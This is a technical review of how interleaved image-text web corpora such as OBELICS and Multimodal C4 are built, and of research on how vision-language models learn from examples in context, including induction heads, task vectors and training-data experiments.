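Most interleaved documents, in which images and text alternate, come from ordinary web pages, which people rarely write to describe pictures. News reports, recipes and shop listings use photographs differently, so the relationship between an image and the text around it varies a lot. That relationship also depends on how developers decide where in the text each image belongs.

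### Keeping images where the page puts them

The code of a web page arranges headings, paragraphs and images in a tree, which gives their order on the page. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) used this order to build M3W, a private dataset of interleaved documents for training the Flamingo models. They extracted text and images from about 43 million pages and put a marker in the text wherever the page had an image.

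Researchers at Hugging Face and two universities built an open counterpart, *OBELICS* (2023), from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They started with 41.2 billion documents and removed non-English pages, duplicates and badly written text, which left 1.1 billion. They then stripped out menus, advertisements and other generic material, and downloaded about 2 billion images.

Further filters removed images that were very small, very large or oddly proportioned, and those with words like "logo" in their web addresses. The researchers also dropped any image that appeared more than ten times in the dataset, since these were often icons or advertisements. They excluded pages with no images or more than 30. This left 141 million documents with 353 million images and 115 billion text tokens. At least half of the documents contain only one image.

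This method preserves the author's layout, but the layout doesn't show which passage an image illustrates. A photograph may illustrate the paragraph above it, the paragraph below it or the whole article.

### Assigning images to sentences by similarity

To build *Multimodal C4*, Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023) started with C4, an existing text corpus whose creators had already cleaned the text. Because that cleaning might have removed the words next to an image, Zhu and colleagues ignored the page layout. They collected the images from each page, removed duplicates, small icons, banner-shaped images and adult content, and used CLIP to score how similar each remaining image was to each sentence.

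They discarded images that scored below 0.15 with all the sentences. They then chose a different sentence $a(i)$ for each image $i$ so as to maximise the total similarity

$$\sum_i s_{i,a(i)}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the score of image $i$ with sentence $j$. The table gives an illustration with invented scores.

| Sentence | Photo A: a dog carrying a stick on a beach | Photo B: two dogs by the sea |
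|---|---|---|
| "We took the dogs to the beach." | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| "The younger one found a stick." | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| "The car smelled of seaweed for a week." | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Both photographs score highest with the first sentence. Placing both there would give a total of 0.59, but each sentence can take only one image. The best permitted assignment puts photo B with the first sentence and photo A with the second, for a total of 0.56. Swapping the photos would give 0.50.

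Compared with placing every image at its most similar sentence, this rule lowered the average similarity in the real corpus only slightly, from 0.245 to 0.240. It also spread the images out, raising the average share of sentences with an image from 22% to 34%.

The rule probably makes web pages a little more like captions. CLIP gives high scores to sentences that name visible things, so an image can end up beside such a sentence even if the page's author put it next to an anecdote. Kamath and colleagues also found that CLIP models handle negation and spatial relations poorly, so the scores may not separate two sentences that differ only in one of these.

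Zhu and colleagues leave open whether an image goes before or after its sentence during training. Photo A can help the model predict "stick" only if it comes before the sentence.

### How many images, and how much text around them

Developers have since made interleaved corpora from other sources and in other languages. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025) describes a "multimodal textbook" made from 75,000 instructional videos, in which still frames alternate with the teacher's words and the text on the screen. *Chitrakshara* (2026) presents an India-focused corpus of web pages in 11 languages. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) scaled the format to 10 billion images in *OmniCorpus*.

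The last two columns below are averages calculated from the totals. The token counts are only roughly comparable, because different tokenizers divide text differently.

| Corpus | Documents | Images | Images per document | Text tokens per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3W | 43 million | 185 million | 4.3 | – |
| Multimodal C4 | 101 million | 571 million | 5.6 | 75 |
| OBELICS | 141 million | 353 million | 2.5 | 326 |
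| Multimodal textbook | 0.61 million | 6.5 million | 10.7 | 115 |
| Chitrakshara | 50 million | 193 million | 3.9 | 155 |

The median document in Multimodal C4 has only 2 images, but a few pages have so many that they raise the average. *OBELICS* reports that such pages often contained little text, along with unrelated or promotional pictures. It also reports that only 61% of the images in Multimodal C4 were unique, compared with 84% in the OBELICS corpus.

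### What a page rewards that a single pair does not

Suppose a web page shows a photograph of a brown dog followed by "This is Biscuit", then one of a white dog followed by "and this is Max". Further down, a third photograph shows the white dog again, and the text continues "Max never shares his stick". Using the text alone, a model might assign the two names equal probability, which gives a loss of 0.69 on the name. It can bring that loss close to zero by matching the third photograph to the second and retrieving the name that followed the second.

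The third photograph and its sentence could also appear as a single caption pair, but training on that pair would not reward this matching. The photograph does not show that the dog is called Max, so the model needs the earlier text for the name and the earlier image to know which dog has that name.

A page can also reward the model for keeping track of which image a passage refers to. If the text continues "In the first picture he is covered in mud", the model can predict "mud" from the first photograph but not from the most recent one.

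Many pages also repeat a pattern. A car dealer's page might give the colour, type and price below each photograph. After two entries, the model can predict that the third will begin with a colour, and it only has to work out which colour. A single caption gives no such clue to its format, which is why Deitke and colleagues added a length hint to Molmo's captions. A prompt with worked examples has the same repeating layout, and Alayrac and colleagues credit M3W for Flamingo's ability to learn from such prompts.

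Some developers pack several image-caption pairs into one training sequence, as OBELICS did for comparison. The earlier captions may reveal the style of the next one. But the pairs are unrelated, so they don't reward the model for recognising the same dog in two photographs or looking back at an earlier one.

Interleaved documents can reward these skills only if the relevant parts appear in the same training sequence. Alayrac and colleagues trained on random stretches of 256 text tokens with at most five images. At the average density in the table, a stretch of that length would contain about 3.4 images from Multimodal C4 but only 0.8 from OBELICS. In their training experiments, Zhu and colleagues randomly dropped some single-image sequences so that a larger share of the remaining sequences had several images.

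### When the text makes the image unnecessary

A long text gives the model more ways to predict the next word without using the images. It also spreads each image's contribution over more words. Suppose an image lowers the loss by 0.69 on each of ten words. The average reduction is 0.26 per token over the 27 tokens of an average caption in LAION-5B, but 0.02 per token over the 326 tokens that accompany an average image in OBELICS. The total reduction per image is the same, but a batch with a fixed number of text tokens contains about twelve times as many images if it consists of captions. A model trained on long documents may therefore lower its loss faster by getting better at predicting web text than by using images better.

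Flamingo's frozen backbone limits this, although the layers added to it can still learn some of the text's regularities.

Checks suggest that most images in the filtered corpora are relevant to their text. The OBELICS researchers inspected 250 documents and judged that in 90% of them all the images were clearly related to the text. Zhu and colleagues checked 836 images from 200 documents and found that 87.7% fitted the topic of the document and 80.4% fitted the assigned sentence. The first result counts documents and the second counts images, so the figures don't show that OBELICS is cleaner. A document with six images has more chances to include an unrelated one than a document with a single image.

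Requiring an image to be related to the text also doesn't ensure that it helps a model predict the text. A portrait of a minister above an article about her is clearly related, but it barely helps to predict the article, because the text itself gives her name and says what she did.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a filter that comes closer to what the loss rewards. Its developers cut each figure, table and equation out of scientific PDFs as an image, then measure a language model's perplexity on the page's text with and without these images. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so a drop in loss from 2.30 to 2.08 lowers it from about 10 to 8. Decorative images typically lower perplexity only slightly, while experimental figures and diagrams often lower it noticeably.

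This "visual gain" estimates how much information the images add to the text, but the estimate depends on the model used to measure it. If that model can't read a certain kind of diagram, the filter may discard pages that a better model could learn from.

Other developers filter by how well images match the text. Qwen removes segments that contain only text or poorly matched images, and requires a minimum ratio of images to text in very long books. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes putting images from academic PDFs back at their original places in the text, then checking that the images and text are similar. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) gives a reason for such work, describing raw interleaved data as extremely noisy. It also reports that earlier developers typically used small amounts just to adapt models to several images and mixed layouts.

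A similarity check and a visual-gain filter can give different results. A sentence that fully describes a photograph would score well on similarity, but if it comes before the photograph, the image adds little to the words that follow.

### Which images a word can attend to

The attention mask sets which positions each token can attend to, so it determines how a model can use earlier images. In Flamingo, as in the cross-attention design that Böhle and colleagues formalise, text can attend directly only to the most recent image.

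In the example with the two dogs, the position that has to predict "Max" can attend directly only to the third photograph. It can get details of the second photograph only through the words "and this is Max". Cross-attention first adds the details to the representations of those words, and the backbone's ordinary attention can then carry them to the later position. The model therefore has to store the fact that the dog's coat is white at those words, before it is clear that the coat will matter.

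In a LLaVA-type model, the visual tokens of all three photographs are in the same sequence, so later text can attend to all of them. The third photograph's tokens can also attend to the second's, so the model can compare the two dogs before it reaches the next word. Flamingo can't do this because it encodes each photograph separately.

This makes the input longer for a LLaVA-type model. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 tokens per image, so a page with 30 images would take up 17,280 positions before counting any text. Flamingo compresses each image to 64 vectors and keeps them outside the text sequence.

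Alayrac and colleagues report that their mask worked better than letting text attend directly to all earlier images. It also let Flamingo benefit from up to 32 images in a prompt, although the model had trained on at most five per interleaved sequence. But the mask makes image placement more important, because a paragraph about the first photograph that comes after the second attends directly to the wrong one.

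Chen, Han and colleagues argue in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* that the mask makes models rely less on earlier images. They tested two models that use the mask: OpenFlamingo, which was trained on LAION captions and Multimodal C4, and IDEFICS, whose training data include OBELICS. With four worked examples in the prompt, removing the examples' images left OpenFlamingo's accuracy on VQAv2 questions at 53.6% and lowered IDEFICS's from 54.9% to 53.7%. Removing the image the question was about cut accuracy to 36.7% for OpenFlamingo and 38.6% for IDEFICS.

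The mask can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-VL showed the same pattern without it, scoring 74% with the examples' images and 75.6% without them. The test may also not need those images, since a model can usually answer a question about the last photograph from that photograph alone. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can't use earlier images.

On captioning, by contrast, IDEFICS's score fell from 97.5 to 67.8 when Chen and colleagues deleted the examples' images, but only to 88.8 when they replaced them with blank ones. Blank images have no useful visual information but keep the alternation of image and text, so most of the drop from deleting the images seems to come from breaking that pattern rather than from losing what the images showed.

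### Shuffling images and improving their match with the text

*2.5 Years in Class* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled the images within 20%, 50% or 100% of the documents before training on them. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks hardly changed with models trained on Multimodal C4, fell moderately with OBELICS, and fell sharply with the multimodal textbook. The researchers conclude that image order matters little in web documents.

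The number of images per document could explain some of the difference. A random shuffle leaves an average of one image per document in its original place, however many images there are. With the averages in the table above, shuffling every document would move about 60% of the images in OBELICS, 82% in Multimodal C4 and 91% in the textbook. This may partly explain why shuffling did more harm with the textbook than with OBELICS. It can't explain why shuffling did the least harm with Multimodal C4, since it moves a larger share of the images there than in OBELICS.

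Perhaps any image from a page in Multimodal C4 suits the page's sentences about equally well, or the model had learned so little from the images that shuffling them could do little harm. Shuffling also separates each image from the text about it, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of order from that of a poorer match. Moving each image together with its passage would test order alone.

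Image position still matters to some extent at test time. *M-DocSum* (2025) examines models that summarise documents containing images. Moving the images lowered the scores of closed and larger models by less than 17.7%. Training on the task made the drops smaller but didn't eliminate them.

There is also some evidence that a better match between images and text helps. Researchers further trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same number of samples from each corpus, then tested it with one worked example in the prompt. One corpus was a stricter subset of Multimodal C4, in which at least 75% of each document's images have a similarity above 0.25 with their sentence.

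| Corpus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multimodal C4 | 19.4% |
| Multimodal C4, stricter subset | 20.7% |
| OBELICS | 22.8% |
| Multimodal textbook | 31.1% |

The stricter subset gained only 1.3 points, and it also has fewer faces and a limit on the number of images, among other differences. The textbook's much larger lead could be due to its subject matter, since it teaches mathematics and science, which most of the benchmarks test. On OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge, the textbook scored 31.2%, slightly below OBELICS at 31.7%.

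Adding more images is not enough. When the researchers used a method that extracted 18 million frames, many of them nearly identical, instead of 6.5 million from the same videos, the textbook's average fell from 31.1% to 22.1%. *CoMM* (2024) reports better results with worked examples after training on a corpus whose images and text matched more closely. According to *CI-VID* (2025), CoMM's developers took pages from selected websites and used several models to filter out incoherent pairs.

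The shuffling experiment and the comparison of corpora measured accuracy, not what changed inside the models. Chen and colleagues examined the internals of already trained models. They hid the image vectors of either the examples or the final question, then compared the last layer's hidden states and attention with those from the normal prompt. They conclude that the models mainly use the latest image, but they did not vary the training data.

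Alayrac and colleagues tracked the gates that control how much Flamingo's cross-attention layers contribute. The gates opened quickly in every layer during training, and generally further in later layers. The researchers warn against reading much into this difference, since activation size may also vary with depth. The model trained on captions, videos and M3W together, so the measurements don't show what the interleaved documents contributed.

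A more direct test would train one copy of a model on the original corpus and another on a shuffled version. Researchers could then use attention knockout to block the route from an earlier image to a later passage about it. If the original layout teaches a model to keep track of images, blocking this route should harm the first copy's predictions more than the second's.

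## How models learn from examples that mix images and text

On the web page about Biscuit and Max, a model could predict a dog's name by matching a new photograph to an earlier one and repeating the name that followed it. Answering from worked examples in a prompt often requires the same operation. In text-only models, researchers have traced much of this ability to two kinds of attention head that work in sequence. A VLM built on such a model may have these heads before it is trained on any interleaved documents.

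### Finding a match and copying its label

A prompt might contain a photograph of a brown dog, the name "Biscuit", a photograph of a white dog, the name "Max", and finally a new photograph of the white dog. For simplicity, this example assumes that each photograph takes up a single position.

In an early layer, a previous-token attention head copies information from each position to the next. The vector at "Max" then contains the name together with a description of the white dog, and the vector at "Biscuit" contains a description of the brown one.

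In a later layer, an induction head compares the new photograph with each earlier position $j$. The better the match, the higher the score $s_j$, and the scores determine the attention weights:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

If "Max" scores 6, "Biscuit" scores 2 and all other positions score far lower, "Max" receives about 98% of the attention. The head copies the name from that position, and the model predicts "Max".

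The circuit needs both steps. Without the first, the new photograph would match the earlier photograph of the white dog but not the name that follows it, because the vector at the name's position would contain nothing about a white dog. The circuit also works with names the model has never seen, because it only has to copy them.

The first step is harder in a real VLM. In LLaVA-1.5, the position just before a name might hold one of the image's 576 patches or a colon from the prompt template. Other heads would have to gather a description of the whole dog at that position before the previous-token head could copy anything useful.

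### Learning the circuit from one kind of data first

Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, avoided this difficulty by training two-layer transformers on artificial items that each take up one position. An item is a noisy copy of its class's prototype $\mu_k$:

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets how much the items in a class vary. Each class has one of 32 labels. The network reads eight labelled items, then has to label a ninth from one of the same classes.

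During training, a network can lower its loss by memorising the label of every class in its weights or by copying the label from the matching example in the prompt. A larger number of classes $K$ favoured copying because it makes memorising harder. Higher burstiness $B$, the number of times each class appears in a prompt, also favoured copying. For example, eight examples with $B = 4$ contain two classes, four times each. To measure copying alone, Huang and colleagues tested the networks on new classes and on familiar classes with their labels swapped.

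When trained on only one kind of item, larger networks memorised more and needed more varied data before they learned to copy. Networks also needed more varied data when they used rotary position encoding than when they used a simpler method that gives each position its own vector. Many current language models use rotary position encoding to represent word order.

Huang and colleagues then added a second kind of item to stand in for images, with the first kind standing in for text. They trained a network on 8,192 classes of the first kind, then attached the second kind through a small connector and trained on both together. Each example now consisted of one item of each kind and a label. With $B = 4$, 256 classes of the second kind were enough for the network to copy labels reliably. Larger networks now needed less variety in the data rather than more.

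They conclude that the first stage builds the circuit and the second only has to convert new items into a form the circuit can use. This fits how developers build LLaVA-type models, starting from a language model that has already learned from varied text.

However, every example and query contained both kinds of item, so the experiment doesn't quite match a prompt of labelled photographs. When Huang and colleagues replaced the second kind with zeros at test time, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 33.6%. When they replaced the first kind instead, it fell to 6.3%, about chance for the 16 labels used in this stage. Training with 256 classes therefore did not produce a circuit that works on image-like items alone, though some of the drop may have occurred because zeros are unfamiliar input.

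In a test of the second stage with real photographs from 16 Mini-ImageNet classes, accuracy reached about 58% with $B = 4$. A network that copied one of the two classes' labels at random would score about 50%, so this is weak evidence that 16 classes are enough.

### What happens without the text stage

When Huang and colleagues trained on both kinds of item from the start, the results reversed, and the number of classes in the second kind mattered more than the number in the first. For example, with $B = 4$ and 2,048 classes of each kind, accuracy was 59%. Raising only the first kind to 16,384 classes gave 56%, while raising only the second gave 89%. The pattern was uneven, as one network scored 58% while networks trained on similar data scored close to 90%.

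Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to position. The label comes right after the item of the second kind, so a previous-token head attends to that item first. A network that already has a circuit still relies on the kind of item it learned from, while a new network forms its circuit around the item next to the label. Reversing the two items would test this explanation, because the first kind should then matter more in joint training.

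If this explanation is right, findings about how LLaVA inherits in-context learning from text may not apply to early-fusion models. In those models, the circuit could form around images or text, depending on how the training documents arrange them.

### The same heads in a full-sized model

To test whether these heads produce the answers, Huang and colleagues removed them from the small network. They then removed the five strongest heads of each type from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a VLM with 576 attention heads in its backbone, and tested it on 50 questions from a task called Open-MI. In this task, the model gets two labelled photographs and has to choose the right label for a third.

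| Heads removed | Small network | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 74% |
| Previous-token | 19.9% | 65% |
| Induction | 6.2% | 58% |
| Both types | – | 56% |
| Guessing | about 6% | 50% |

In the small network, removing the induction head reduced accuracy to chance. This result is less striking because a two-layer network has few other components that could take over, and Huang and colleagues don't report what happens when other heads are removed.

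The same comparison with random heads is missing for Qwen, where it matters more. Removing all ten heads reduced the number of correct answers from 37 to 28 out of 50. Removing ten random heads might do almost no damage, as the neuron experiments on GPT-J would suggest, or it might cause part of the same drop. With only 50 questions, the remaining accuracy of 56% is also too close to the 50% expected from guessing to show whether the model kept any of the ability.

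The evidence that Qwen inherited the heads is stronger. Huang and colleagues ranked the heads separately in the VLM and in its text-only backbone, which received written descriptions instead of the photographs. Seven of the VLM's top ten previous-token heads were among the backbone's top 20. If the two rankings of 576 heads were unrelated, the average overlap would be only 0.35 heads. Huang and colleagues report similar agreement for induction heads but do not give separate counts.

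When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 100 examples of the task, its previous-token heads stayed about the same, while its induction heads attended more to the matching label as accuracy rose. Even before this training, the model's answer was always one of the labels in the prompt, but afterward it was more often the right one. This resembles the second stage in the small network, although the test used only 16 examples.

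*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in Gemma3-12B, a VLM from Google. It compared the heads that retrieve information from text in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Some of the strongest 5% were the same in both versions, while others ranked that high only in the instruction-tuned one.

### More examples can make captions worse

The small networks show how data could shape in-context learning, but not whether web documents have this effect. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) compared seven existing VLMs on captioning as the number of examples in the prompt grew. For each test photograph, they put the most similar COCO photographs and their captions in the prompt, with the closest match last.

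Four of the seven models were trained on interleaved data: OpenFlamingo, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, and Idefics2 before and after instruction tuning. The other three, LLaVA-1.5 and two versions of InstructBLIP, were trained on single images with text. The researchers report that models trained on interleaved data generally improved with more examples, while the others got worse. However, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave stayed about the same, and one version of InstructBLIP levelled off at eight examples.

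That version of InstructBLIP uses Flan-T5 as its language model, whose text training included prompts with worked examples. The other version, which uses Vicuna, continued to decline. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that the VLM could draw on what Flan-T5 had learned from text, which would agree with Huang and colleagues' account. But Flan-T5 and Vicuna differ in many other ways.

The comparison between interleaved and paired data has the same weakness. According to dos Santos and colleagues, Idefics2 was trained on 351 million examples and InstructBLIP on 15 million, and the two also have different architectures. MM1 and VILA offer a more direct comparison because their developers varied the training mixture.

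The base and instruction-tuned versions of Idefics2 are easier to compare because they share an architecture and their earlier training. Instruction tuning greatly improved captions when the prompt had no examples, and made the model less sensitive to the prompt's wording. But with many examples, the tuned model scored about 20 CIDEr-D points lower than the base model. dos Santos and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can reduce a model's reliance on examples.

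Part of the gap could come from style, since CIDEr-D gives higher scores to captions worded like human ones, and the COCO examples show the model that wording. An instruction-tuned model that keeps its own style could describe the picture correctly and still lose points. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test both versions on examples that give objects new names, where a model can't answer correctly without using the prompt.

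### Nine photographs and a 4,096-token limit

LLaVA-1.5 failed most severely, and its score fell to zero with eight or more examples. There is a simpler explanation for this than the model having trained on only one image at a time.

Eight examples and the final photograph make nine images. At 576 tokens each, they take up

$$9 \times 576 = 5{,}184$$

positions. LLaVA-1.5's backbone is a version of Vicuna built on Llama 2, which has a context limit of 4,096 tokens. The images alone exceed it by 1,088. Five examples would fit, because six images take up 3,456 tokens and leave 640 for the text. Six examples probably would not, since seven images leave only 64 tokens for all the captions and instructions.

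A score of zero is also more typical of a broken prompt than of a model that can't learn from examples, because that model could ignore the examples and describe the last photograph about as well as it does without them. A language model often produces nonsense when the prompt exceeds its context limit. If the software shortens the prompt instead, it may cut out part of the photograph or the request.

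Dos Santos and colleagues also found that the LLaVA models did better when the prompt contained only the captions of the examples, which is consistent with this explanation. The researchers suggest that the extra images distract the language model. For LLaVA-1.5, removing the images also brings the prompt back under the limit. Replacing them with black images would not, because a black image takes up as many tokens as any other.

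dos Santos and colleagues do not report prompt lengths, so overflow is a likely explanation rather than a proven one. It also cannot account for everything. InstructBLIP compresses each image to 32 tokens, so nine images take up only 288, yet its Vicuna version still got worse with more examples. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave remained stable, but its language model is Qwen rather than Vicuna, so comparing it with LLaVA-1.5 does not isolate the effect of interleaved data either.

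### When the captions are enough

Dos Santos and colleagues replaced the examples' images with black ones and kept the captions to find out what the images contribute. Most of the models scored about the same. Both versions of InstructBLIP improved on two of the three captioning benchmarks.

Removing the images entirely affected some models more than replacing them with black images, which keeps images and text alternating. The base version of Idefics2 got much worse without images, especially with few examples, probably because it had learned from documents in which images and text alternate.

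Chen and colleagues had earlier concluded that the text of the examples matters much more than their images. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) had found that when the examples resembled the question, the models did no better than a majority vote over the examples' answers. If five of eight similar photographs have the answer "black", a majority vote gives "black" without using the new photograph. The models also tended to copy the answer from the last example.

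Despite these results, the models may still be able to use the images. When the examples resemble the test photograph, their captions already describe much of what is in it. A caption about two dogs on a beach helps with another photograph of dogs on a beach, and the first photograph adds little. The images matter more in a task like naming Max, where the text alone does not show which dog has which name.

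Attention weights show only part of what a model uses. The table summarises what dos Santos and colleagues found with five examples in the prompt.

| Model | Where attention went |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Image tokens in early layers, with little attention to the examples' captions |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | The examples' captions in early and middle layers, with very little attention to their images |
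| Idefics2, base | The last few images in early layers, and the examples' captions later |
| Idefics2, instruction-tuned | Very little to the middle of the prompt after the first layer |
| InstructBLIP with Vicuna | Mostly images in middle and late layers, with little attention to the captions |

InstructBLIP attended to images more than the other models did, but it captioned better on two benchmarks when the images in the examples were black. Black images also barely changed the distribution of attention. Heads can therefore attend to an image position without the image's content improving the answer.

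The change in Idefics2 after instruction tuning is more informative, because the model both attends less to the middle of the prompt and benefits less from examples. To test whether the reduced attention causes the reduced benefit, researchers could block attention to the examples in the base model and see whether its scores fall to those of the tuned version.

### One task, described in words or pictures

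In-context learning sometimes requires more than copying a label from the examples. If the examples are "Greece: Athens" and "Italy: Rome", the answer for France is not in the prompt. The model has to infer that the task is to name the capital, then answer from what it learned in training.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) studied how VLMs represent such a task in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. They gave a model five examples and recorded its internal vector at the colon just before the next answer. They then inserted this "task vector" at the same place in a second prompt, which contained only a new image, such as a picture that stands for a country. If the model named the country's capital, the vector must have encoded the task.

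The vector worked even when the examples were text and the query was an image. Luo and colleagues also took task vectors from the text-only language model that each VLM was built on and inserted them into the VLM. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the colour of a food.

| How the model received the task | LLaVA-1.5 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% | 18% |
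| Image examples in the prompt | – | 43% |
| Task vector from text examples in the VLM | 32% | 51% |
| Task vector from text examples in the language backbone | 37% | 52% |
| Most common answer in the examples | 14% | 14% |

The vectors from the language model backbone worked at least as well as those from the VLM itself. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2, compared with 0.58 for mismatched vectors. Training on images had evidently preserved much of how the language model represents a task.

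Idefics2 seems to represent the tasks similarly whether the examples are text or images. In both cases, the logit lens often decoded the vector in the model's middle layers to a word that summarises the task, such as "currency", although the decoded words were noisier for images.

Luo and colleagues also note that task vectors from text worked better in Idefics2 than image examples in the prompt. That advantage depends on one task, giving the word for an animal's young, where the vector scored 62% and the image examples 12%. Averaged over the other five tasks, the image examples scored 49% and the task vectors 48%.

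A task vector can select a task the language model already knows how to do, such as naming the capital. Unlike an induction circuit, it can't carry a new fact from the examples, such as that the white dog is named Max, because a general instruction to name the dog doesn't contain that fact. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies a related method to Flamingo-type models, averaging the activations of selected attention heads instead of taking the whole vector at one position.

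### What interleaved data may add

Huang and colleagues' results can seem to conflict with those of dos Santos and colleagues. If a VLM inherits its circuit for in-context learning from the language model, it is unclear why interleaved data should matter. Luo and colleagues show that a model can represent a task without applying it to an image, which may explain why the data matters.

LLaVA-1.5, the clearest case, scored 18% on the image queries when given text examples in an ordinary prompt, barely above the 14% it would get by always giving the most common answer. Inserting the task vector raised this to 32%, although the vector came from the same kind of text examples. The ordinary prompt therefore led the model to form a useful representation of the task, but the model mostly failed to use it on image queries.

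Idefics2 failed in the same way with text examples but did well with image examples, whose format is closer to the interleaved documents it had trained on. This is consistent with interleaved data teaching a model to use an inherited ability on images, at least in a familiar format. The data need not have created the ability.

For the induction circuit to work on images, heads must bring enough information about each image to the position of its label, and the description of the new image must match that of the earlier one. Training on single captions rewards neither of these. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) makes a similar distinction between constructing a task from the examples and transferring it to the query.

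One could test this account by training two copies of the same language model on the same number of images and words, one on single caption pairs and the other on interleaved documents. If interleaved data create the circuit, the copy trained on interleaved documents should have stronger induction heads even on text-only prompts. If interleaved data mainly make an existing circuit usable, the two copies' induction heads should be equally strong on text and differ only on images.

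### Changing attention or changing the data

If models neglect the examples' images, one remedy is to increase attention to them. In *True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (2025), Chen and several of the same colleagues proposed DARA, a method that fine-tunes a model to rebalance its attention between image and text tokens. They also introduced TrueMICL, a set of tasks that a model can solve only by using the images in the examples. For instance, the model may have to work out from several pictures whether to add or multiply two coloured numbers. They report that DARA substantially improves performance on such tasks.

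In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce this benefit on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They tested it on 11 tasks with a general instruction that did not reveal the rule. Its average accuracy was 62.3% with or without DARA, and it was also 62.3% with Wang and Li's method, which rebalances attention without further training. The methods may have helped the models they were designed for, but they evidently do not help every VLM.

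Qwen3-VL could recognise what was in the pictures. On two TrueMICL tasks, it was almost always right when it first described the pictures in words and then answered from the descriptions. When it answered from the pictures themselves, it scored 78.3% if the question described the task and 44.8% if it did not. As with LLaVA-1.5 and the task vectors, the model could do each part of the task but often failed to combine them.

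Shabtay and colleagues therefore changed the training data. Their dataset, MIME, contains 23,578 prompts, each with one to five labelled pictures and a final picture to label. The labelling rule, which is never stated in the text, might involve the number of sides of a polygon or the sum of the numbers on a triangle. Fine-tuning on MIME raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 62.3% to 77.4%.

They also retrained LLaVA-1.5-13B on its original instruction data plus either MIME or the same number of conversations about several images. POPE, in the last column, tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in a photograph.

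| Training data | TrueMICL | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 18.9% | 84.2 |
| With multi-image conversations | 21.5% | 54.1 |
| With MIME | 39.7% | 85.2 |

This is good evidence that training data affect in-context learning, because the architecture and backbone stayed the same. Context length is not a problem either, since the tests used at most four examples and the five images took up 2,880 tokens. Accuracy doubled even though MIME made up only about 3% of the mixture.

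The comparison with multi-image conversations is less clear. The model trained on them dropped 30 points on POPE, which suggests that something in that run damaged the model more generally and may also have lowered its TrueMICL score. So the result doesn't rule out a larger benefit from other multi-image data, including web documents.

MIME's puzzles also resemble some of those in TrueMICL, so training on MIME might raise a model's TrueMICL score just by making it better at puzzles. To test this, Shabtay and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the same final pictures with the rule written out and no examples. It scored 61.5% on TrueMICL, compared with 59.0% before training and 76.2% after training on MIME. Most of the gain therefore came from training with examples.

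Hiding the rule helped, but less than the researchers' emphasis on it suggests. When they stated the rule alongside the examples, the model still achieved 71% of the full gain when tested with two examples and 56% with four.

They then left out each example's label half of the time during training. This increased attention to the examples' images in the later layers, but the average score stayed at 77.4%, so the extra attention again did not lead to better use of the images.

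Even the original Qwen3-VL-8B used the images to some extent. With four examples, shuffling the pictures among the labels lowered its TrueMICL accuracy by 30.5 points. In dos Santos and colleagues' tests, black images changed little, probably because similar captions were enough, and perhaps also because the models were older. The strongest models still have difficulty. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.1% on TrueMICL overall, but only 36.1% on its clock task.

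*Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that many correct answers followed from a wrong or incomplete account of the rule, so accuracy can hide a failure to learn from the examples. In most of these cases, the model's written reasoning barely mentioned the examples, even when the model was instructed to use them.

### When examples make a model look again

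Examples can also change how a model uses the final image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that contradict what they learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. Models often answer "two" when asked how many legs are visible.

With 16 examples in the prompt, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose by 27.2 percentage points on these questions, but by only 2.9 points on questions about ordinary pictures. This difference suggests that the examples taught the model more than the answer format, which should have helped with both kinds of picture. Smaller versions improved less and were hardly affected when the examples' labels were shuffled.

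Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and *LatentLens* to find image tokens that decode to the misleading cue, "peacock", and others that decode to the relevant cue, "leg". In Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, the examples shifted attention from the "peacock" tokens to the "leg" tokens. The researchers then blocked the "peacock" tokens without giving any examples. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, this raised counting accuracy by 14.2 points, more than blocking the same number of random image tokens did. The "peacock" tokens therefore contributed to the errors, which the attention measurements alone could not have shown.

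It is less clear how much the pictures in the examples contributed. Even without the picture, an answer of "five" to a question about an animal's legs suggests that the pictures may be unusual and that the model should count. Repeating the experiment with the examples' images blacked out would show whether the text alone is enough.

The examples did not reliably help the model count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task where it had no misleading expectation to overcome. For some numbers, accuracy was lower than without examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples help a model choose an ability it already has, but do not make a weak ability reliable.

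## What happens when the training mixture is changed

Several groups have trained the same model repeatedly while changing little besides the data. Most measured only benchmark scores or losses, which can show that the data changed what a model does, but not which of its internal computations changed.

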